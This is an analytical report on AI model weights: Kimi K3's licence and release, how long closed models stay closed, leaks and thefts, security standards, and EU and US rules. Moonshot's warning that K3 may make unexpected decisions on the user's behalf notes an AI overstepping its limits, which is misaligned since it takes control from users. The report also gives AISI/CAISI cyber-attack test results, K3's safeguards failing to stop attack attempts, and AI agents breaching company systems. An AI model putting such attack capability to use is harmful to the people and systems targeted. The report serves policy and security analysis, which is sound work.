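Moonshot published Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence, with one added requirement that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name. K3's own licence keeps this requirement and adds a stricter one.

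The new clause applies to companies that sell access to language models and give customers real control over the inputs, settings or training data. If such a company and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million in any 12 months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. That total includes revenue from unrelated business, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*. Interconnected called the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models already exceeds it. The clause exempts companies that use K3 only internally and those that reach it through Moonshot or its certified partners.

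The licence lets Moonshot give away K3's weights and still charge the businesses most able to profit from them. It does little to prevent misuse, since a criminal running K3 privately has no reason to seek an agreement with Moonshot.

The licence change also caused some confusion. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) wrongly reported that K3 had a modified MIT licence, which only its predecessor had. Willison noted that Moonshot itself calls K3 "open weight" and avoids the term "open source".

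### A government test four days before the weights

Neither Moonshot's launch post nor its model card includes safety results. The company did warn in the launch post that K3 could be too proactive and "make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf", and advised developers to set firm limits in their instructions.

The main public test before the release came from two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, tested whether K3 could write working attacks for 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. It also tested K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Breaking in completely takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

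| Test | GLM-5.2, the best open model in June | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score on the Chrome flaws | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher than K3 |
| Full control of the target program | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps completed on the network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 was therefore well behind the best closed models but ahead of anything the public could download. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models managed six and seven. With so few attempts, K3's true success rate could be from under 1% to about 45%. If it is 10%, someone who can try ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. But the simulated network had no defenders, and failed attempts on a real network might set off alarms.

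The testers also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Publishing the weights therefore removed little protection from refusals, but it let attackers run the model outside Moonshot's servers, where the company could not detect them and close their accounts.

The testers could run only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they published nothing on biology. AISI wrote in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it intended to test K3 on the same basis as earlier open models once the weights were public. Those fuller results would come too late to affect the decision to publish. Moonshot could have avoided this by giving the testers the weights before publishing them, as Z.AI did for vetted security partners with GLM-5.3.

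Even a partial test before the weights were published was an improvement on earlier cases. CAISI evaluated an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025, but it dates the release of that model's weights to 6 November, which left hardly any time to test it first. A former State Department official, writing in Just Security, took the K3 assessment as proof that governments can test a new model and publish the results within days. The official recalled that CAISI had also tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release but that the results weren't published for months. There is no sign that Moonshot would have changed K3's release date if the results had been worse.

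### Models the same companies kept closed

Baidu does not appear to have published X1, a model that reasons at length before answering. It launched X1 on the same day as ERNIE 4.5, and Fortune reported at the time that Baidu would open its "Ernie AI models" from 30 June. A reader could easily have taken that to include X1, but it was not among the ten models Baidu released.

The next generation also seems to have stayed closed. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (Wang, 2026) describes a model that handles text, images, audio and video. A single training run produces a family of versions with different depths and numbers of experts, so Baidu could presumably have published a small one at little extra cost. Ten months after the report, it does not appear to have released the weights of any of them. Baidu may have turned to open models in 2025 mainly to catch up, in which case its policy could change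 again with its market position.

Alibaba's Qwen group, known for its many open models, keeps some closed. In spring 2026 BestHub listed Qwen 3.6-Plus as closed, with API access and no weights. In August Alibaba released the much larger Qwen3.8-2.4T under Apache 2.0, according to morinaga (2026), in *Notable this week*. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) lists an unnamed model of 2.4 trillion parameters as previewed on 19 July. This was probably the same model, in which case it was closed for about a month. The BestHub and morinaga accounts are brief and informal, but they are enough to show that Chinese companies do not always open their models and that the ones they keep closed are not always the largest.

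### What a regulator could see on launch day

The public could not download Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, but could eleven days later. A regulator could have learned of this change in advance, because Moonshot had given the release date in its launch post. By 25 July, Hugging Face's *Upcoming release* (2026) was showing a countdown, and 230 people had signed up for an alert.

Press coverage could mislead readers who had not read the announcement. On 18 July, the Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) described K3 as open-source, nine days before anyone could download it.

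ERNIE 4.5 would have been harder to judge, even with more notice. By 16 March 2025, Baidu's date for publishing the weights had been public for a month, but the weights published in June may not have exactly matched the model offered in March. A regulator who tested the March service would have learned roughly what to expect in June but would still have needed to test the published files.

Baidu, Moonshot and Mistral all kept release dates that they had set by the time their services opened. When a promised release is a few weeks away, tests that start late may not finish before the weights are out, which is a reason to treat the model as open as soon as the developer makes the promise. A fair objection is that developers can miss their dates, as xAI did with Grok 3, and a company that cancels its release would have met stricter requirements unnecessarily. But with such a short wait, starting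 the tests early wastes little effort if the release falls through.

Stricter treatment could also discourage developers from announcing when they will publish weights. A company that expected extra duties to begin with the announcement could stay silent and then publish at a week's notice, as xAI did with Grok-1. A regulator would do better to ask every developer at launch, in confidence if necessary, whether it plans to publish the weights, which version it would publish and which partners already have a copy.

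## How long closed models stay closed

Moonshot kept Kimi K3 closed for 11 days, while xAI kept Grok 2 closed for more than a year. There are ten well-documented cases from 2019 to 2026 of a closed model's weights later becoming public. For most, the closed period starts on the day outsiders could first use the model. For GPT-2 it starts with OpenAI's announcement, and for Miqu on the earliest date a customer could have had it.

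| Model | First offered | Weights public | Days closed | Route | Who else held copies | Was it the model people had been using? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full size | 14 February 2019 | 5 November 2019 | 264 | Staged release | Up to four research partners | Yes |
| Stable Diffusion | August 2022 | August 2022 | 12 | Early upload | Approved researchers | Probably |
| NovelAI's first anime model | 3 October 2022 | 6 to 31 October 2022 | 3 to 28 | Theft | Nobody known | Yes |
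| LLaMA | 24 February 2023 | 2 or 3 March 2023 | 6 or 7 | Leak, almost certainly by a recipient | Approved researchers | Yes |
| Miqu | 27 September 2023 or later | 28 January 2024 | At most 123 | Leak by a customer's employee | Early customers | A rounded copy of it |
| Grok-1 | 3 November 2023 | 17 March 2024 | 135 | Developer's choice | Nobody known | No, only its base model |
| Grok 2 | 13 August 2024 | 23 August 2025 | 375 | Developer's choice | Nobody known | Roughly |
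| ERNIE 4.5 | 16 March 2025 | 30 June 2025 | 106 | Release on a promised date | Nobody known | A close relative |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 11 | Release on a promised date | Probably hosting partners | Probably |
| Mistral Large 4 | 6 October 2026 | 29 October 2026 | 23 | Release on a promised date | Unclear | No, a version with more training |

The ten closed periods lasted 106 days on average, taking NovelAI's as 3 days, LLaMA's as 7 and Miqu's as 123. Five of them ended within 23 days. The four leaks, counting Stable Diffusion's early upload, came after an average of 36 days, and the six releases by developers came after an average of 152.

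### Why the average misleads

These figures are very weak evidence of how long a closed model usually stays closed. All ten models are in the table because their weights came out, so the average leaves out models that are still closed.

The table also overrepresents short closed periods among recent models. A model launched in October 2026 could appear in it by early December only if its weights came out within about two months. If another October model opens in 2028, it will eventually add a very long period, but it is not in the table yet. The short times for Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4 are therefore poor evidence that closed periods are getting shorter.

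Many of the best-known models have no publicly known copy of their weights at all.

| Model | First offered | Years closed by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 11 June 2020 | 6.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 30 November 2022, in ChatGPT | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 3.7 |
| Claude, first version | 14 March 2023 | 3.7 |
| NovelAI V3 | 15 November 2023 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 1.0 | 6 December 2023 | 3.0 |
| AlphaFold 3 | 8 May 2024 | 2.6 |
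| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 2.6 |
| Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 1.8 |

Even Grok 3, the newest of these nine, has been closed longer than Grok 2 was. Adding the nine models' time closed so far to that of the other ten raises the average from 106 days to 651, which is too low because the nine are still closed.

### A dataset that records release mode

A fair estimate would start from a list of closed models that someone drew up without knowing what happened to them later. The nearest thing is a database from the research group Epoch AI, which covers 3,731 models and records what access the public has to 2,881 of them. Its categories include downloadable weights, API access, access only through a hosted product, and no release.

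Epoch AI's database could supply a list of closed models but not how long each stayed closed. It gives each model one publication date and has no field for when closed weights later became public, so a researcher would have to look up each closed model's history separately. It also has no category for gated weights. Epoch AI describes the list as non-exhaustive and aims mainly to include models that were state of the art, highly cited or very widely used. A niche commercial model such as NovelAI's or an unannounced one such as Miqu could easily fall outside those criteria.

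### How survival analysis counts models that are still closed

Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends before all the patients have died or relapsed. Leaving out the survivors makes a disease look deadlier than it is, and recording the last day of the study as their date of death is also wrong. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains the usual solution, which is to treat these patients as "censored". Researchers use the fact that a censored patient survived for at least a certain time, without guessing how much longer.

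GPT-4 is censored in this sense at 3.7 years. For Miqu, only an upper limit is known. Its closed period lasted at most 123 days and may have been much shorter. Clark and colleagues call this left censoring, and analyzing it requires different methods.

The standard tool for ordinary censored data is the Kaplan-Meier estimator. *S*(*t*) is the estimated share of models still closed after *t* days. In the notation of *Review of statistical methods for survival analysis using genomic data*, adapted slightly, the formula is:

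*S*(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *dᵢ* ÷ *nᵢ*), for all *tᵢ* ≤ *t*

Each *tᵢ* is an age at which at least one model's weights became public, *dᵢ* is the number of models whose weights became public at that age, and *nᵢ* is the number still closed and under observation just before that age. The symbol ∏ means the terms are multiplied together.

ERNIE 4.5 became open after 106 days as a closed model, Grok-1 after 135 days and Grok 2 after 375. Grok 3 was still closed after 656 days. Anthropic's Mythos Preview went to a limited group of companies in early April 2026 and had been closed for about 240 days by 5 December.

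| Age in days | What happens | Models under observation just before | Multiply by | Estimated share still closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 106 | ERNIE 4.5 opens | 5 | 4/5 | 80% |
| 135 | Grok-1 opens | 4 | 3/4 | 60% |
| About 240 | Observation of Mythos Preview ends | 3 | – | 60% |
| 375 | Grok 2 opens | 2 | 1/2 | 30% |
| 656 | Observation of Grok 3 ends | 1 | – | 30% |

The estimate counts Mythos Preview as closed only for the period in which it could be observed, then leaves it out. Grok 2 is one of two models still under observation when it opens, so its release halves the estimate. Simply counting the models still closed would give two out of five, or 40%, but this would be wrong because Mythos Preview may open before it reaches 375 days.

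The method does not determine which models to include. Applied to all 19 models in the two longer tables, the formula gives 9 out of 19, or 47%, still closed after 375 days. If the closed group includes only GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude and Gemini 1.0, the share is 5 out of 15, or 33%. Adding to the 19 another hundred models that have stayed closed for more than a year, which would not be hard to find, raises the share to 92%. The ten openings are fairly easy to list because they made news, so the result depends almost entirely on how hard someone looks for models that stayed closed.

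Clark and colleagues also warn that the method works only if censoring is "noninformative", meaning that patients who drop out of observation have the same prospects as those who remain. Observation of all AI models ends on the same calendar date, which is mostly harmless. But the newest models have been observed only briefly by then, and they may differ from older ones in how well developers protect them and whether developers plan to release them openly.

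Leaks and open releases need separate treatment because a model can no longer leak once its developer has published it. Statisticians call this a competing risk. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of patients with Fanconi anaemia, some of whom die before they can develop the blood cancer under study. Treating those patients as censored assumes that they could still get cancer later, and so overstates the risk.

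One way to estimate the chance of a leak is to multiply the chance that a model is still closed just before each leak by the fraction of the remaining models that leak at that point, then add up the results. For the 19 models, this method gives a 21% chance of a leak and a 32% chance of an open release within 375 days. Treating the released models as censored would put the chance of a leak at 23%. The difference is small here, but it would grow if more developers opened their models early.

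### The rule of three

GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the first Claude and Gemini 1.0 have been closed for a combined total of about 21 years, with no known publication of their weights. The yearly risk of publication could still be fairly high, because 21 years is a small sample.

Suppose each model has the same small chance of becoming public at any moment, adding up to a rate *r* per year. The probability of seeing no events in *N* model-years is then e^(−*rN*). The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the record is the one that makes this probability 5%:

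e^(−*rN*) = 0.05, so *rN* = 3.00 and *r* = 3 ÷ *N*

With 21 model-years, the upper bound on the rate at which such models stop being closed is 3 ÷ 21, or about 14% a year. At that rate, about half of them would still be closed after five years.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who report no complications. The paper restricts the rule to more than 30 patients, but the exact calculation for 21 gives 13%, close to the rule's 14%. Lowering the bound to 1% a year would take 300 model-years without an event, for example 60 closed models over five years each.

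The 14% bound is the highest rate that the record does not rule out, and the most likely rate is much lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that using a 95% bound to be cautious can backfire when the number goes into further calculations, and that it is better to state a prior belief and update it. If a forecaster's prior knowledge is worth about as much as having seen one leak in 50 model-years, adding 21 model-years without a leak makes that one in 71, or 1.4% a year. A more pessimistic forecaster, who starts from one leak in 5 model-years, ends up at one in 26, or 3.8%. These starting points are invented, but both results are far below 14%.

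### Where the 14% bound breaks down

The most serious problem is that the five models chosen are famous ones already known not to have leaked, which guaranteed a count of zero events. This reverses the mistake in the first table. A bound of 14% would be valid for models chosen in advance by a rule, such as every API-only model above a certain size. The leak of NovelAI's first model would count as an event in any sample of API-only models that included it.

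The models are not independent either. Three of the five belong to OpenAI, and an intruder who reached one of them might well reach the others. Counting years of exposure by company instead of by model gives 6.5 for OpenAI, 3.7 for Anthropic and 3.0 for Google, or about 13 in total, which raises the bound to 23% a year.

Most of the 21 years also fall after the models had lost much of their value. By 2026 there was little reason to steal GPT-3, because anyone could download a far better model. If only each model's first two years count, the five models provide 10 model-years and the bound is 30%.

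Some thefts go unreported. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a hacker with strong views about open source might publish stolen weights, but a state probably would not. Publishing them would harm its diplomatic relations, and the developer could recognise its own model, for instance by entering a secret phrase that it had trained the model to respond to. A state could gain more by running the stolen model in private, especially if the developer had not yet released it.

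A secret theft does not end a model's closed period, which is measured by the time to public weights, but it does defeat the purpose of keeping a dangerous model closed. If outsiders learn of only a fraction *p* of thefts, the upper bound on the theft rate is 3 ÷ (*pN*). With *N* = 21, that is 29% a year if half of all thefts come to light. If only one in five does, it is 71%, which is too high to be of much use.

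Companies can also fail to notice that they have exposed their own data. Sidorkin's *AI Platforms Security* reviews incidents at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, and LLaMA was the only model among them whose weights leaked. Most of the other incidents involved customers' details, chats or internal files. In one, Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally left 38 terabytes of private data, many times the size of a large model, open to outsiders from 2020 until a security firm found it in 2023. There is no public evidence that anyone misused the data.

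Past rates may not continue. Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's report. Developers are adding data centres run by providers whose security varies, attackers are getting help from better AI, and tighter controls on ordinary access make the weights themselves more tempting to steal.

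Larger models, however, take longer to copy out. If a company limits outgoing traffic from the servers that hold a model to 10 megabits a second, transferring a file of 1.56 terabytes, the size of Kimi K3, takes more than 14 days. At that rate, NovelAI's model of about 2 gigabytes would have taken less than half an hour.

### How well developers protect their weights

A short record without known thefts proves little, so the strength of the defences matters more. The US research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five security levels for model weights.

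| Level | Whom the defences should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Each step up in security is a considerable burden. RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and the upper levels make work much less convenient for staff. In 2024 it concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since set out a first version of detailed requirements, but meeting them would still take much more work.

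The experts disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The levels are therefore informed judgements about which attackers would be kept out, and nobody can test the highest ones.

ASL-3, the third level on Anthropic's own scale, is a separate standard from RAND's SL3 despite the similar name. Anthropic adopted ASL-3 in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4, partly to keep the weights from being "illicitly obtained", according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

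According to rud.is, Anthropic says in its August 2026 risk report that this protection covers cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states with previously unknown ways to break in. The protection is therefore close to RAND's SL3 against outsiders and somewhat below it against employees. The report lists ten controls, including approval by two people before anyone gets access to the weights, and the public version redacts Anthropic's caveats on six of them.

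Anthropic also says that no leading developer can currently stop the attackers it leaves out. This is stronger evidence about Anthropic, which has little reason to understate its own security, than about its rivals, whose defences it cannot inspect. The company evidently thinks the industry should aim higher. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends protection against insiders, including the chief executive, and names RAND's SL4.

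No theft from the largest developers is publicly known. Capable states may not have tried very hard, or one may have succeeded and kept quiet, and the public record cannot show which. The record is better evidence that criminals and activists have not succeeded, because they would be more likely to sell or publish what they took.

### Access without the weights in 2026

Two incidents at Anthropic in 2026 show outsiders getting further than the company intended without, as far as anyone has reported, obtaining any weights.

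In April, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so they could strengthen their security before models with similar hacking skills became common. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), an article based on Bloomberg's reporting, members of a private chat group were using the model the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks.

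Anthropic's later account, as rud.is summarises it, appears to describe the same incident. Contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key that let them send requests to several models, and could reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning of it and said that no weights or customer data were involved. Jungco reported at the time, in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, that Anthropic had found no sign that the problem had spread beyond the vendor's systems.

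"Leaked" is a misleading word for this, because Anthropic could still cut off the group's access. Anthropic reacted quickly once it found out, but two weeks is long enough to do harm with a model that is good at finding security flaws.

David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access, which made unauthorised use almost inevitable. He also concluded that China must already have breached the model, but that does not follow. Although a foreign intelligence service can probably send requests to a model if a chat group can, it would have to get past a separate set of defences to copy the weights.

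Many more people may be able to use a closed model than its customer list suggests. About 50,000 people working through outside vendors had access to Anthropic's models to rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters against biological weapons did not run on that traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. The weights stayed closed, but that traffic lacked one of the main protections that closed access is supposed to provide.

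The second incident came in October. Researchers at the security start-up Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details but no model weights, and accused Cathedral of overstating the risk, according to eSecurity Planet (October 2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...*

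In both cases outsiders reached other things but apparently not the weights, which is mildly reassuring. The cases are less reassuring about Anthropic's suppliers, which were involved both times. Anthropic itself said the weights were safe, and no one outside the company can independently confirm it.

### Did API-only models stay closed longer than gated ones?

Models with fewer copies in circulation should leak less often, and a simple count supports this. Six models had gated weights at some point: GPT-2, Stable Diffusion, LLaMA, Miqu, Mistral Medium 3 and, since November 2024, AlphaFold 3. Three of the six leaked. Fifteen were available only through an API, website or app: the other models in the two longer tables, plus AlphaFold 3 during its first six months. Of these 15, only NovelAI's first model leaked.

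The comparison has to account for age, because leaks tend to happen early and many of the API-only models are old. The logrank test, which Clark and colleagues describe, does this by comparing models only at the ages when a leak occurred. If gating made no difference, each leak would be equally likely to involve any model still closed at that age, so each leak adds the gated share of those models to the expected number of gated leaks.

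| Age at leak | Model that leaked | Gated models still closed | API-only models still closed | Expected gated leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | NovelAI (API-only) | 6 | 15 | 0.29 |
| 7 days | LLaMA (gated) | 6 | 14 | 0.30 |
| 12 days | Stable Diffusion (gated) | 5 | 13 | 0.28 |
| 123 days | Miqu (gated) | 4 | 11 | 0.27 |

The expected total is 1.13 gated leaks, against 3 in reality, and 2.87 API-only leaks, against 1. For each group, the test squares the difference between the real and expected numbers and divides by the expected number:

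(3 − 1.13)² ÷ 1.13 + (1 − 2.87)² ÷ 2.87 = 4.3

If gating made no difference, a result of 4.3 or more would occur by chance about 4% of the time. This evidence is suggestive, but four leaks are too few for the percentage to be accurate, and small changes weaken it. For example, excluding Stable Diffusion, whose weights leaked just before a planned open release, raises the percentage to 11%.

The gated group also leaves out some models that never leaked, which makes gating look worse. Such models attract less notice than leaked ones do. Meta, for example, had shared earlier language models with researchers before LLaMA, apparently without a leak. Adding five gated models that never leaked would bring the figure to about 21%.

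Still, the direction is probably right, since gating puts more copies in circulation. AlphaFold 3 is the main evidence that gating can last.

The two groups differ more clearly in how they became public than in when. The weights of six API-only models came out, five of them because the developer decided to publish them. When only the developer holds a model, the developer's plans have so far been a much better guide to when the weights will appear than the chance of a break-in.

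## What the law requires when a closed model's weights become public

Most of the legal rules that mention weights are about theft, although most API-only models whose weights became public were released by their developers. As of December 2026, the main texts in force are the European Union's AI Act, its code of practice, and California's SB 53. New York's RAISE Act, which is similar to SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

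### The EU's test for systemic risk

The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk". According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

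Article 51 does not mention release mode. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria the Commission considers when it designates a model individually, starting with the number of parameters, the training data, the computing used and the types of input and output. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* comes closest to mentioning release mode, allowing thresholds to reflect "the way the model will be placed on the market" or how many people it may affect. Recitals help courts interpret a law but impose no duties, so the Commission may take release mode into account but does not have to.

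Two models with the same training and abilities therefore get the same designation even if one is closed and the other open, and a leak does not change a model's designation. Release mode matters for smaller models, because the Act excuses free and open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties for developers of designated models: evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against digital and physical intrusion. The duties have applied since August 2025. Hill (2025) reported in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the Commission could enforce them from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for existing ones.

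### What the Code of Practice adds

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out in detail how a developer can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign when the Code came out. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

Signatories must protect weights against theft and unauthorised release. Their defences must work against insiders and, at a minimum, outside attackers as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to a million euros to spend. Signatories also keep a register of every device and location that holds the weights of an unreleased model. Meta would have struggled to keep such a register for LLaMA once it was emailing download links to researchers.

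The security duty for a model lasts "until its parameters are made publicly available for download" or the developer securely deletes them. The Code does not specify who has to make them available, so on a literal reading the duty ends even if a thief posts them. This makes some sense, because there is little left to protect once the weights are public.

Under a second exemption, which has wider effects, a model needs no such protection if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This is sensible because a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than one available for free. But open models improve quickly. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.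 If the same lag held for other abilities, the Code could stop requiring protection for a leading closed model within seven months.

Other companies could also try to use the exemption after a leak. If someone posted the strongest closed model online, every signatory with a weaker model could argue that it no longer had to protect its own. Relying on the literal wording would be risky, because a regulator could answer that the Code should be interpreted in a way "focused on systemic risk assessment and mitigation". It would be simpler to amend the text so that only weights published with permission count.

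Signatories to the Code must send an initial report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes theft of the weights, even if nobody was hurt. They must then update the report at least every four weeks until they have dealt with the incident, and send a final version within 60 days after that.

It is less clear whether the five-day rule covers a leak by someone with permission to hold a copy. The Code defines exfiltration as access to weights, or their transfer, "from their secure storage" by an unauthorised actor or by the model itself. An intrusion like the one at NovelAI clearly qualifies. But the employee who leaked Miqu may have been authorised to open the file, which was in the customer's storage rather than Mistral's. The Code elsewhere includes "accidental model leakage" among insider threats, so its drafters considered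 more than theft by outsiders, but they did not write that into the reporting rule.

### A planned opening under the Code

The Code does not name publication of the weights as an event that requires a new assessment, but signatories must update their risk report when the case for calling a model's risks acceptable no longer holds. If it no longer holds because of a deliberate change to the model, they must finish a full new assessment before offering the changed version.

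The Code lists "release and distribution strategies" and the ease of removing safeguards among the sources of systemic risk, and both change when a developer publishes a model's weights. The developer therefore has only a weak argument that publishing the same weights changes who has the model but not the model itself. The argument would have been weaker still for Mistral's Large 4, which the company trained further before publication.

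Timing is a practical problem even for a company that accepts the duty. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for testing most systemic risks. Kimi K3 was available as a service for seven business days before its weights came out, and Large 4 for 17. Both periods are too short, so the tests would have to begin before the service opens. A signatory acting in good faith may also send its full risk report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim report. For a model launched on 16 July 2026, as K3 was, the extended deadline would have been 6 August, ten days after the weights became public.

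The Code's examples of safety measures include limiting API access to approved users and "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially". A developer can cite these measures when it argues that a model's risks are acceptable. The word "initially" suggests that the drafters expected some of these models to open later, which makes it more surprising that they did not write a rule for that step.

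### California and New York

SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which it defines as broadly capable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a model weight as a "numerical parameter" of a frontier model that training adjusts and that affects the model's output for a given input.

Weights also appear in the definition of a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These incidents include "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", but only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If criminals stole a frontier model and posted it online, the developer would have nothing to report under this clause until someone was hurt or killed, and it might never learn that its model was involved.

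The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that includes how they secure "unreleased model weights". SB 53 does not define "unreleased", but the term presumably covers any weights the public cannot download. Otherwise, a company could stop describing its security as soon as it offered the model through an API. The law lets each company choose its level of protection but requires it to follow the framework it publishes.

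SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. Deploying includes making the model available to others for use or copying, so opening an API counts. If the company later publishes the same weights, the model is neither new nor modified, and the law does not clearly require another report. Giving outsiders a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, an exception that might have covered Meta's release of LLaMA to researchers.

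New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions, including the condition that weight theft must lead to death or injury. It sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has happened. Fines for large developers can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry.

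An earlier version of New York's bill was much stricter about weights. It would have required a developer to disclose "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of the weights if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of serious harm, according to National Law Review's summary. That version would have covered most leaks of a dangerous model. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with lawmakers. The amended text follows California's wording.

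| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In use, voluntary | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Computing threshold | 10²⁵ operations, or designation | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Must weight theft cause injury before the developer reports it? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Usual deadline for the first report | 5 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
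| New assessment before a planned opening | Probably, but not stated | Not clearly required | Not clearly required |

For a theft of weights, the EU's five-day deadline matters more than New York's, which looks like the strictest, because the theft may never trigger the American deadlines.

### The withdrawn export rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Among other things, this rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, an idea that reappeared in the EU's Code six months later.

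Under the rule, a company would have needed permission to send a closed model to one customer in, say, Brazil, but not to put the same file online for everybody, because US export law generally doesn't restrict published information. A developer could therefore have escaped the rule by opening its model, and the rule would not have prevented a planned release.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before most companies would have had to comply, so the controls on weights were never tested in practice.

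On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide. Because Anthropic controlled all public access to the models, the government could enforce the order within days, which would not have been possible if the weights had been published.

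### The 2026 debate over open weights

Kimi K3 set off the latest American argument about open models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios, describes officials considering limits on government purchasing, regulatory pressure and security warnings instead of an outright ban. The year before, the Commerce Department had examined the harsher step of adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would in effect have cut off Americans' access to the laboratories' technology unless they had a licence.

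Within days, American companies including Nvidia, Palantir and Meta signed an open letter against "premature restrictions", Chow (2026) reported on 25 July in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*. They warned that such limits would weaken competition and drive more users to Chinese systems. The signatories had business reasons to say so. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Meta published its own Muse Glimmer about two weeks later. Their point about China is still serious, because an American restriction binds American developers first.

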